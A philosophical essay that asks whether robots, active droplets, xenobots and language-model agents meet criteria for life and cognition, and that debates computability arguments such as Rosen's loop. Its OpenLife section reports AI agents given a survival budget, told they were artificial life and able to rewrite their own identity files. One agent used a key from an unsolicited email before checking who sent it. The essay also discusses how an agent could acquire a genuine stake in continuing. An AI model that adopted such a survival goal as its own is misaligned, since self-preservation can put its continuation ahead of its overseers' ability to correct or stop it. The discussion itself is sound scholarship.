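The first sense has no obvious connection with cognition, since a light bulb also depends on energy. The second has a more obvious one, because a system with a limited store of energy has to divide it between activities and find more before it runs out. Sensing, remembering and anticipating help it do that. Robots have met the second condition since about 1950, when the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built two mechanical "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie. They wandered around the floor and stopped what they were doing to recharge their batteries. Boden accepts that such robots would be alive if metabolism meant only this, but neither tortoise built or repaired any part of itself.

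Boden also asks whether metabolism may stop and start again. She would not call a frozen spore dead even if it turned out to have no metabolic activity at all, provided its metabolism could resume in the right conditions. For Maturana and Varela, by contrast, any interruption of autopoiesis, or self-production, is death. If Boden is right, De Collibus's observation that people can switch a language model off and restart it does not show that the model isn't alive. Whether a spore or a model is alive would depend on what it does while active.

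### Making one's own parts

Enactive writers hold that a system has something at stake because it produces itself. Engineers have begun to give robots a limited form of self-production. *Robot metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2025) describes robots that grow by adding modules they find around them. Each module is a bar that can extend from 28 to 43 centimetres, with a magnet at each end and its own motor, battery and controller. A single bar can only crawl forwards and backwards.

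In the main experiment, six bars joined to form a triangle and a three-pointed star. The triangle then absorbed the star, and the combined shape crawled off a ledge and folded itself into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick to move about two-thirds faster on a slope. In another demonstration, a robot dropped a dead bar and replaced it with one it had found.

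Wyder and colleagues allow a robot no physical help except from robots made of the same components. But human operators controlled the bars from a keyboard, so the experiment shows that a robot's body can grow, not that it can maintain itself. The bars also come ready-made. Wyder and colleagues compare them to the 20 or so amino acids from which organisms assemble their proteins. The comparison is partly fair, since people also need ready-made materials, including the amino acids their bodies can't produce. But a single bar, unlike an amino acid, can already crawl and do much of what the finished robot does. The robots therefore have only a small degree of self-production.

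A cognitive system also may not need to make all of its own parts. Boden discusses artificial retinas and cochlear implants, which supply information that a person consciously uses, even though metabolism neither produced nor maintains them. Nobody thinks that someone with an implant has less of a mind. But the rest of that person is alive, so implants show that cognition can survive the replacement of some parts, not that it would survive the replacement of all of them.

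### Having a boundary

Cognition relates a system to its surroundings, so something has to distinguish the two. A cell does this with a membrane that it makes itself. Maturana and Varela did not count a self-sustaining network of reactions as autopoietic if a container held it together. Yet the reactions might be the same whether glass or a membrane surrounded them. The membrane makes it clearer which system has to survive, but it is harder to see why a membrane would affect what the network could sense or learn.

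Some organisms also don't make their own boundaries. The bacterium *Carsonella*, which lives inside insects, lacks genes for making membranes. Godfrey-Smith thinks it is probably better regarded as part of the insect's cell, so even biologists can't always say where one living thing ends.

Arend Hintze's *Self-Replicating Language Models* notes that a language model is enclosed in a file, though unlike a cell it doesn't build its enclosure. The file also doesn't regulate what the model takes in, which is much of what a membrane does. For an agent, a more useful boundary may be the one between what it can alter directly, such as its own notes, and what it has to find out about, such as a web page. This boundary depends on what the agent can do, so it moves if someone gives the agent more permissions.

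### Being at risk and acting against it

Enactive writers require adaptivity as well as being at risk, since a sandcastle is at risk from the tide but does nothing to protect itself. An adaptive system detects when it is drifting towards breakdown and counteracts the drift. Some of the hardest cases are active materials, which are synthetic substances that move under their own power.

*What is a Minimal Model of Cognition?* describes experiments in which researchers put a droplet of oil into strongly alkaline water. A fuel in the oil reacts with the water at the droplet's surface and makes the surface tension uneven. The oil then circulates, which moves the droplet and brings fresh fuel to the surface. The droplet keeps moving until the fuel runs out. It also follows differences in acidity, and in 2010 István Lagzi and colleagues used such behaviour to make droplets find the shortest path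 through a maze, as the slime mould *Physarum* does.

The researcher Matthew Egbert thinks these droplets may act to satisfy needs of their own. The reaction runs faster in more alkaline water, and the flow it creates carries the droplet towards such water, so the reaction helps bring about conditions that favour it. In Noema's *The Surprisingly Lifelike Behavior Of Mindless Material*, Egbert makes the related point that organisms influence and select their surroundings as well as having to cope with them.

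The philosophers Leonardo Bich and Alvaro Moreno reply that the water alone determines the droplet's direction, whereas a bacterium's movement comes from the same organisation that keeps the bacterium alive. It is also doubtful that the droplet benefits from swimming towards alkaline water. If its fuel supply is fixed, the faster reaction there uses up the fuel sooner, so the droplet could stay active for less time.

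Droplets leave chemical waste behind them and tend to avoid it, much as a slime mould avoids its own slime. But a slime mould stops avoiding its slime when it has no unexplored ground left. The droplets do not adjust like this, since they respond only to the chemistry at their surface, while the slime mould responds to its situation as a whole.

In 2009 Egbert and Di Paolo had themselves pointed out a similar weakness in computer models of autopoiesis. In most of the models that show any behaviour, that behaviour is part of the process that maintains the system, so one can't stop without the other. A bacterium, however, can stop swimming and go on living. Because its behaviour is partly independent of its self-maintenance, it can swim when that helps and save energy when it doesn't.

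In *Active materials*, McGivern (2019) argues that active materials can serve as minimal models of cognition only if they count as cases of it, in a very inclusive sense of the word. *What is a Minimal Model of Cognition?* avoids this conclusion. A droplet can show that solving a maze requires no internal map, which is useful to know about organisms even if the droplet isn't cognitive.

The recharging robot has the regulation that the droplet lacks, because its behaviour is separate from its upkeep and it acts before its battery is empty. But its existence is not precarious like the droplet's. If the robot fails, its body stays as it was, and someone can charge it a year later.

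### Reproducing with variation

Evolution explains how organisms came to have senses that help them survive, but viruses cast doubt on the idea that only an evolving thing can be cognitive. An influenza lineage evolves fast enough to escape last year's vaccine, yet a single virus particle doesn't adjust its behaviour to what has happened to it.

Boden gives a reason not to make evolution a requirement for an individual to be alive. If an organism had to belong to an evolving, reproducing species to be alive, a mule's status would be in doubt because of something outside the mule. The same reasoning applies to cognition, since a mule can learn its way home even though it will never have offspring. Reproduction with variation may have been necessary for cognition to arise on Earth without being necessary for every cognitive individual.

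Hintze tested whether language models could meet the Darwinian definition of life, which requires reproduction, variation that offspring inherit, and differences in reproductive success. Exact copying isn't enough, because selection can't favour one identical copy over another. Selection without reproduction isn't enough either. For example, engineers often use a method modelled on natural selection to improve bus timetables, which can't reproduce.

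Very small language models can meet the definition in principle, and selection can adapt them to narrow tasks. Hintze compares them to viruses because their environment supplies much of what they need, as a host cell does for a virus. But reproduction with inherited variation is currently infeasible for a large, capable model, both technically and economically.

If that comparison is right, some language models could be alive in the same sense as viruses. We would learn little about cognition from this, since the models that can evolve can do very little else, and the models that prove theorems don't evolve in this way.

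### Machines made of living cells

Xenobots are engineered from living cells. In 2020 Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston, Michael Levin and Josh Bongard used a computer to search for shapes that moved well in simulation, then built some of them from skin and heart-muscle cells taken from embryos of the frog *Xenopus laevis*. The xenobots were less than a millimetre across. Contractions of the heart cells moved them, their wounds closed after the team cut them, and they lived for about a week on the yolk already in their cells.

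A xenobot has a metabolism in Boden's strongest sense, because its cells maintain and repair themselves. It also has a boundary and can die. But it can't feed, so it can't seek food as the bacterium does when it swims towards sugar. In 2021 the same group reported that xenobots could push loose frog cells into piles, some of which developed into new xenobots. This is reproduction of a kind, but the new xenobots get their genes from the loose cells, not from the xenobots that gathered them. Evolution would need some way for offspring to inherit their parents' differences.

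Xenobots show that a designed thing can maintain itself, and that an imposed purpose and an intrinsic goal can exist in the same object. The computer selected a shape because it moved well, which mattered to the researchers, while the cells kept themselves alive as frog cells do. But this ability came from the frog cells, so xenobots don't show that anyone can build a self-maintaining system from parts that aren't alive. There is also much better evidence that xenobots move and heal than that they learn.

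### Language-model agents that have to pay their way

A more direct experiment, *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), gave capable AI systems a reason to keep themselves going. It ran six language-model agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. Two used a Claude model, two a Gemini model, one a GPT model and one a smaller local model. Each agent had a long-term memory, access to online services, and files it could rewrite that described who it was and how it should act. The agents had no assigned jobs.

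The experiment used a budget as its version of metabolism. Every use of the language model cost money, and an agent that had spent everything would count as dead. The agents started with a fixed balance of $600. None earned enough to keep going before the money ran out, so from 9 May the team paid a basic income of $15 a day. In mid-June a stranger bought a book of essays that the first agent, sami, had written and published. The sale brought in $5, the only income the paper reports an agent earning for itself.

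Some of the agents' behaviour did change in ways that could help them last. Early in the run, software woke sami every five minutes, and sami spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. After the team lengthened the interval, sami rewrote its self-description as a message to "the next self who wakes up". Another agent, liv, used a password-like key from an unsolicited email before checking who had sent it. Afterwards, the agents began recording how much they trusted each contact. They also became easier to tell apart by the content of their unprompted writing, though not in conversation.

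It is hard to say how much of this arose from the pressure to survive. The agents' original software included an instruction that they had no independent goals and should not pursue self-preservation. In late April the team removed it and told the agents they were artificial life, living in the real world. Unprompted activity then rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the new wording from anything that emerged on its own. They also changed the system repeatedly during the run, and the agents could learn what the experiment was about. The experiment had no comparison group of agents without a budget.

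They do not claim to have created life or achieved autopoiesis. They attribute the agents' lack of money partly to online identity checks and phone verification, which make it difficult for software to earn any. But they also found that models that solve a problem well when given it are much worse at finding the problems they would have to solve to keep operating. Self-maintenance may therefore be a separate skill that training on set tasks does little to develop.

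The table compares the systems with a bacterium.

| System | Energy | Own parts | Boundary | Action against breakdown | Reproduction with inherited variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Finds its own | Makes them | Makes it | Yes | Yes |
| Virus | None of its own | The host cell makes them | A coat, from the host | No | Yes |
| Oil droplet | Uses fuel, and can absorb more from the water | No | Forms by itself | Disputed | No |
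| Recharging robot | Recharges itself | No | A casing | Only against a flat battery | No |
| Robot made of modules | Batteries in the modules | Adds finished modules | Changes as it grows | Replaces dead modules, under human control | No |
| Xenobot | Stored yolk | Its cells maintain them | Yes | Heals, but can't feed | No |
| OpenLife agent | A budget, mostly from people | Rewrites its files, not its network or hardware | Unclear | Tries to earn, but needs an allowance | No |
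| Hintze's small models | From their environment | With much help | A file | No | In principle |

No artificial system built from non-living parts has the bacterium's full set of features, and more competent systems don't necessarily have more of them. The OpenLife agents are easily the best at solving problems, but they do less to maintain themselves than a xenobot does.

### Whether a survival goal from a designer can become the system's own

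Suppose a designer gives a robot the goal of staying in operation and builds it to run only as long as it finds power. Does the goal become intrinsic to the robot because the robot must pursue it to keep running, or is it still the designer's?

Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, separate two issues that this question combines: whether a system can judge how well it is doing, and where its standard of success comes from. They discuss reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and learns which behaviour earns more. Unlike a thermostat, which registers only how far the room is from the target now, a reinforcement learner can also take into account what an action led to much later, so it does assess its own behaviour. But its standard of success comes from people, who write the rule that assigns the rewards. Rafiee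 and Sutton conclude that autonomy in the enactive sense "remains unrealized". This is a position paper with no experiment, but Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, so the admission carries some weight.

Enactivists think better rewards would not solve the problem. In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) argue that a body with sensors and motors isn't enough for things to have meaning for a robot. The robot also needs adaptivity and constitutive autonomy, meaning that its own processes produce and sustain it. On this view, the designer of the power-seeking robot has only attached an instruction to a body that would exist anyway. The robot keeps its goal in memory when it runs out of power, whereas a starving bacterium eventually loses its means of searching for food.

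A functionalist would answer that a goal is whatever guides a system's behaviour, makes it try another way when the first one fails, and makes some results count as failures. If the robot's goal does all this, it is the robot's own, whoever wrote it, just as a bacterium's goals are its own although evolution supplied them. The functionalist can also cite Villalobos and Ward, who doubt that enactivists have derived purpose from the dynamics of living systems. If self-production doesn't explain why a bacterium has purposes, then a robot's lack of self-production doesn't show that it has no purposes.

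This is a good answer about goals, but it doesn't settle whether the robot has anything at stake, which takes more than dependence on a rule. If a farmer keeps a dairy cow only as long as she gives plenty of milk, the cow's survival depends on her yield, but a high yield isn't one of her goals. If she understood the rule, she might make a high yield a goal, as a prisoner who must work to eat acquires a reason to work. But the rule would give her that reason only because she already had a stake in staying alive, which the rule couldn't have created.

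The OpenLife budget is a rule of this kind. When the team introduced a basic income, running out of the original $600 stopped being fatal, although nothing about the agents had to change. The budget can make money matter to an agent that already has a stake in continuing, but it probably cannot give an agent that stake.

A designer could replace the rule with a physical dependence. Rafiee and Sutton suggest that self-maintenance for an artificial agent could mean maintaining the state of its battery, the integrity of its hardware, or its learned competence. Learned competence could be made to depend on power, because the main memory of an ordinary computer loses its contents unless circuits refresh them many times a second. A robot could store everything it has learned, including its tendency to look for power, only in this kind of memory, with no backup. If it failed to find power, it would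 lose the skills and dispositions that made it the agent it was, without anyone having to enforce a rule.

Some enactivists have proposed something similar. In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) examine whether artificial agents could have "sensorimotor autonomy", meaning stable patterns of sensing and acting that sustain themselves and could be a basis for values. Barandiaran gives a similar account of habits that last only while an agent exercises them. Anyone who accepts such patterns as self-maintaining has little reason to exclude the forgetful robot just because a designer set it going.

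An enactivist who requires a system to produce its own material parts can still object that the robot's chips came from a factory and would survive its failure. This is a real difference from a cell, although a dead bacterium also leaves behind molecules that another cell can use. The enactivist therefore has to explain why a system has something at stake when it can lose its material parts, but not when it can lose everything it has learned. Appealing to constitutive autonomy restates the requirement for material self-production without explaining this difference.

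A survival goal can therefore become a system's own even if a designer wrote it. For that to happen, the system must lose the goal, among other things, when it fails, and its success must keep it going. The OpenLife agents don't meet this condition, because their models and files would remain intact after they ran out of money. The forgetful robot would come much closer, although it might be far less intelligent.

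Making a robot fragile would not improve its memory or reasoning, so self-maintenance can be necessary for cognition only if cognition means more than such abilities. Engineers also have good reasons not to build a fragile robot, since customers want machines that keep their data when the power fails. Godfrey-Smith accepts that people might create living activity artificially, but he expects them to do it by a different path from the one AI and robotics have usually followed.

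## Whether a computer can do everything living cognition does

Instead of building a self-maintaining body, engineers might simulate one. Suppose a program reproduced the chemistry of a bacterium as it swam towards sugar. People who ask whether such a program would have the bacterium's cognition often run together three claims:

- *Description*: some computation describes what the bacterium does, as an equation describes the path of a ball.
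- *Simulation*: a computer can run that computation and produce a matching sequence of states.
- *Instance*: the running program is itself doing what the bacterium does.

Whether a simulation of something is also an instance of it depends on what is being simulated. Meteorologists can describe a rainstorm with equations and simulate it, but the simulation is not a rainstorm. As John Searle pointed out in 1980, it leaves nobody wet. A pocket calculator simulated on a laptop, however, does calculate, since typing in 7 × 8 gives the same answer, 56, as a physical calculator would.

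### What the Church–Turing thesis covers

In the 1930s a "computer" was a person who did calculations by following instructions. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each gave a precise account of what such a person could work out with pencil, paper and unlimited time but no insight. Turing described an abstract machine, now called a Turing machine, and Church used a notation for functions called the lambda calculus. The two accounts are equivalent. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person could calculate by following fixed rules.

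Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026) explain in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?* that nobody can prove the Church-Turing thesis, because "anything a person could calculate by following fixed rules" is an informal idea. The evidence for it is that every general model of computation so far can compute the same functions. These models also share the same limits, such as Turing's result that no program can tell for every program and input whether the program will stop.

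The thesis concerns calculation by rule, so it doesn't establish whether a cell's chemistry follows such rules. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger, physical version, in which a universal computer can simulate every finite physical system. This would support the claim that computers can describe and simulate organisms, but it is a conjecture about physics. Radioactive decay may be an exception, since no known program can predict when a particular atom will decay, though programs can easily imitate the statistics. Even if the physical version is true, it applies to storms as well as calculators, so it can't show that a simulated organism has cognition.

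### Whether deciding needs something non-computable

Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands are careful to defend only description. Their example, from the philosopher Tim van Gelder, is the Watt governor, a set of spinning weights that steadies a steam engine by opening and closing a valve. Engineers can describe it with equations, but the governor does no calculating. The argument about cognition has roughly these steps:

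1. An organism stays alive only if it responds consistently, so that the same internal state in the same surroundings produces the same change.
2. A consistent response is a mechanism, and an algorithm can describe any mechanism.
3. Computation can therefore describe everything in cognition that works by consistent responses.
4. A chain of mechanisms leaves no gap in which an agent could decide anything.
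5. People experience themselves as deciding. Either this experience is false, or cognition includes something that no algorithm describes.

They want researchers to take the second possibility seriously. They conjecture that some organisms came to exploit a non-computable physical process. Its influence would have to be tiny, because a large disruption would destroy the consistency that keeps an organism alive.

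An earlier conference paper with Adam Rostowski, *Strange (mental) machines*, applies the third step to the enactivists' sense-making. A cell can evaluate its own condition only by changing internally. If the cell must also evaluate those changes before they mean anything to it, the evaluation never ends. If it doesn't need to, sense-making is an ordinary mechanism and a program could describe it.

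The second step doesn't follow from consistency alone, because a rule can always give the same answer to the same question even though no algorithm can follow it. "Say yes if this program will eventually stop, and no if it won't" is a consistent rule, but Turing proved that no program can apply it to every case. Nobody has found an organism that follows such a rule, so the step may still be true of actual organisms.

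The last two steps are really about determinism. If a non-computable process fixed what an organism did, it would leave no more room for a decision than an algorithm does. A random process would interrupt the mechanism, but a random interruption isn't a decision either. Many philosophers think deciding is a mechanism in which a person's reasons determine what she does. If they are right, the experience of deciding can be accurate even if nothing non-computable is involved.

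Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands cite as evidence work by Garvie and colleagues, who used artificial evolution to design circuits directly on a chip to steer robots by sight. The circuits relied on physical peculiarities of the chip, and worked much worse on another chip or even on a different part of the same one. Algorithms that the team derived from the circuits failed to reproduce their behaviour. A description used to simulate a brain could just as easily leave out physical details that matter, though the work doesn't show that a more detailed description would also fail.

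### Rosen's loop

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen argued for a much stronger limit. In *Life Itself* (1991) he claimed to prove that no machine can model an organism. Like Maturana and Varela, he began with the fact that an organism makes the things that do its making. He expressed this in three equations:

*B* = *f*(*A*)

*f* = *Φ*(*B*)

*Φ* = *B*(*f*)

*A* is food, and *f* is the metabolism, including the enzymes, that turns food into the cell's products, *B*. Enzymes wear out, so a repair process, *Φ*, makes new ones from *B*. Something must also replace *Φ*, something else must replace that, and so on without end. Rosen ended the regress by having *B*, which the cell already produces, replace *Φ*. He called such a system "closed to efficient causation". The term comes from Aristotle, who called the sculptor the efficient cause of a statue. An organism takes its food from outside,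 but everything that makes its parts comes from inside. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) accepts that such loops are possible, but objects that the replication step, in which *B* replaces *Φ*, doesn't follow from the rest of the system, so Rosen should have presented it as an assumption about life.

Rosen's proof depends on *B* being both a product and a maker. He held that a computer can represent a system only by assigning each role of a part to a separate state. But if the product and the maker are separate, something has to produce the maker, and the regress returns. By Rosen's definition, a computer can simulate a process only if the calculation finishes, and this one never would.

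Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, answered with a counterexample. In the lambda calculus, the same expression can be a function, an input or a result, so the double role of *B* causes no difficulty. Substituting the first and third equations into the second gives

*f* = (*f*(*A*)(*f*))(*f*(*A*))

This equation defines *f* in terms of itself. The lambda calculus has a standard method for solving equations of this form, and *B* and *Φ* then follow from *f*. Since every expression in the lambda calculus is in effect a program, Rosen's loop has computable solutions.

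Their solution runs forever without producing a finished result, and they offer it only as proof that solutions exist. But programmers have made similar loops that are finite. Yusuke Endoh has published a program that prints a second program in another language. The second program prints a third, and so on through more than a hundred languages until the last program prints the original.

In *A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life* (2006), Dominique Chu and W. K. Ho conclude that some of Rosen's central notions are ill defined and that his proof is wrong.

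Rosen's defenders reply that such programs are simulations, not models. For Rosen, a simulation need only reproduce a system's behaviour, while a model must also reproduce its pattern of causes. Palmer, Williams and Gatherer (2016), in *Rosen's (M,R) System as an X-Machine*, compare simulation to weather forecasting, which doesn't try to account for every influence, and modelling to rocketry, which calculates a path from exact physical laws. Louie and Kercel (2007), in *Topology and life redux*, hold that computer versions of Rosen's loop reveal nothing about its key properties. According to *Rosen's (M,R) system in Unified Modelling Language* (2016), nobody has conclusively refuted Rosen, mainly because every attempt may have altered the system while turning it into code.

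Endoh's programs help show what Rosen's defenders mean. Each program prints the next, but a computer outside the loop does all the printing. Mossio and colleagues agree that no computer produces its own working parts by running a program, and that in this sense life is "definitely not computable". But this supports only the claim that a running program is not an instance of self-production. A simulated storm is not a storm either, yet storms can be simulated. If Rosen's defenders dismiss every program because a computer has to run it, no program could be a counterexample to their claim, and the dispute is about what "model" means.

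Palmer and colleagues hoped to avoid the difficulty by dividing the loop among several machines that exchange messages. López-Díaz, Sayama and Gershenson (2024), in *The Origin and Evolution of Information Handling*, develop this idea and conclude that life involves hypercomputation, computation that no Turing machine can perform. But one ordinary computer can alternate between any finite number of ordinary programs and pass messages between them. A network can exceed a Turing machine only if it is infinite or already contains something non-computable, and López-Díaz and colleagues would have to show that cells meet one of these conditions.

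### Finding out what is relevant

A different argument concerns how an organism comes to have a definite problem. In *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, including the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, borrow the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. Chess is a small world because its rules fix every piece, move and goal. A cook who smells smoke is in a large world. The smoke might come from the toast, a neighbour's barbecue or the wiring, and she has no list of which of the countless features of her kitchen matter.

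Jaeger and colleagues argue that an algorithm always works in a small world, because someone has to specify its problem before it can start. A second algorithm could pick out the relevant features, but it would need a specification too, and so on without end. No one could list all the relevant features in advance, because what is relevant in one situation may have nothing in common with what is relevant in another. Yet all organisms find what is relevant. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that organisms don't do this by algorithm, and that a program can only imitate parts of the process. In *The Reasonable Ineffectiveness of Mathematics in the Biological Sciences*, Garte, Marshall and Kauffman (2025) make the related claim that set theory fails to capture the creativity of evolution.

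The regress is as much a problem for organisms as for programs. If picking out relevant features always required picking out others first, a bacterium could never begin. Jaeger and colleagues explain that it can begin because its ancestors' trial and error over countless generations left it with useful habits, few alternatives and very little flexibility. This is a good explanation, but it ends the regress with a built-in response, which a program can also have. Two short equations capture most of how *E. coli* decides whether to keep swimming towards sugar.

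Systems that learn are a better test than programs with handwritten rules. A language model learns which features of a text matter without being given a list, and it responds to many that its developers never thought of. Jaeger and colleagues answer that people still supply the frame indirectly, even in machine learning without labelled examples. That is true, but an organism doesn't choose its frame either. A fixed learning algorithm can also produce responses that nobody listed beforehand, just as fixed laws of chemistry can produce new species.

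Agents also set subgoals. An agent repairing a program may stop searching one file when an error message points to another, even though the user never said which lines of code mattered. Agents are far from reliable at this in less orderly environments, as the tests with the simulated humanoid and the OpenLife experiment showed. But some do much better than others, which suggests that this is a skill algorithms can have to different degrees.

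Jaeger and colleagues could still appeal to Jaeger's argument that an algorithm's goals come from someone else. That argument may show that nothing is relevant *to the agent*, but it doesn't show that the agent can't find what is relevant to its task.

They conclude, more cautiously, that no algorithm captures the process completely. A simulation doesn't capture a storm completely either, because small errors in a weather model grow until its storms no longer match the real ones. Mossio and colleagues suspect that this kind of chaotic behaviour may also rule out a complete computable model of life. If so, the limit applies to weather as well as organisms, so it can't be what makes organisms cognitive.

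### Whether cognition is more like a storm or a calculator

Jaeger and colleagues also warn against the "equivalence fallacy", which here means concluding that something is a computation because a computer can simulate it. They are right, since a computer can simulate a storm, but a storm is not a computation. Some simulations are still the real thing, however, as when a simulated calculator does arithmetic.

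The two cases differ because a storm has to move air and water, whereas a calculator only has to give the right answers. A simulated calculator does that whatever circuits it runs on. The marks on its screen are numbers only to the people who read them, but this is also true of the original calculator, so the simulation loses nothing. However, anyone who agrees with Adams that cognition needs meaning of its own will require more of cognition than of calculation.

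A program that simulates a bacterium stores a number representing the chemical tags on the bacterium's receptors and uses it to compare the present sugar level with the recent past. The program therefore actually keeps a record and makes a comparison, but it absorbs no sugar, repairs no membrane and can't starve.

Steering is an intermediate case, like the Watt governor's control of engine speed. A simulated governor does not steady an engine by itself, but it will if engineers connect it to a speed sensor and a valve. Computers now control many engines this way. Similarly, the simulated bacterium could steer a small robot towards sugar, although the robot would not benefit from the sugar.

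The same distinction applies to language models, although they are not simulations of organisms. If a model writes a proof and a proof checker accepts it, the proof is real, just as the simulated calculator's answer is a real answer. But a model has no need for food, even if it writes that it is hungry.

Newell and Simon defined thinking by how it transforms symbols, and Hayles defines cognition as the interpretation of information. Agüera y Arcas, who thinks life itself is computational, equates intelligence with prediction. On all these definitions, cognition is like calculation, in that a computer running the right program is actually doing it. For Thompson and Lyon, cognition is something an organism does to keep itself going. On their view, a program that only represents an organism's survival isn't cognitive, just as a simulation of a storm isn't a storm.

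Discoveries about the limits of computation would not settle this disagreement. Even if a computer could simulate a living cell perfectly, Thompson could still say that the simulation produces no part of itself and has nothing at stake. If cells turned out to do something no computer can calculate, computers would still remember, compare and prove theorems, and people who define cognition by such transformations could still call computers cognitive.
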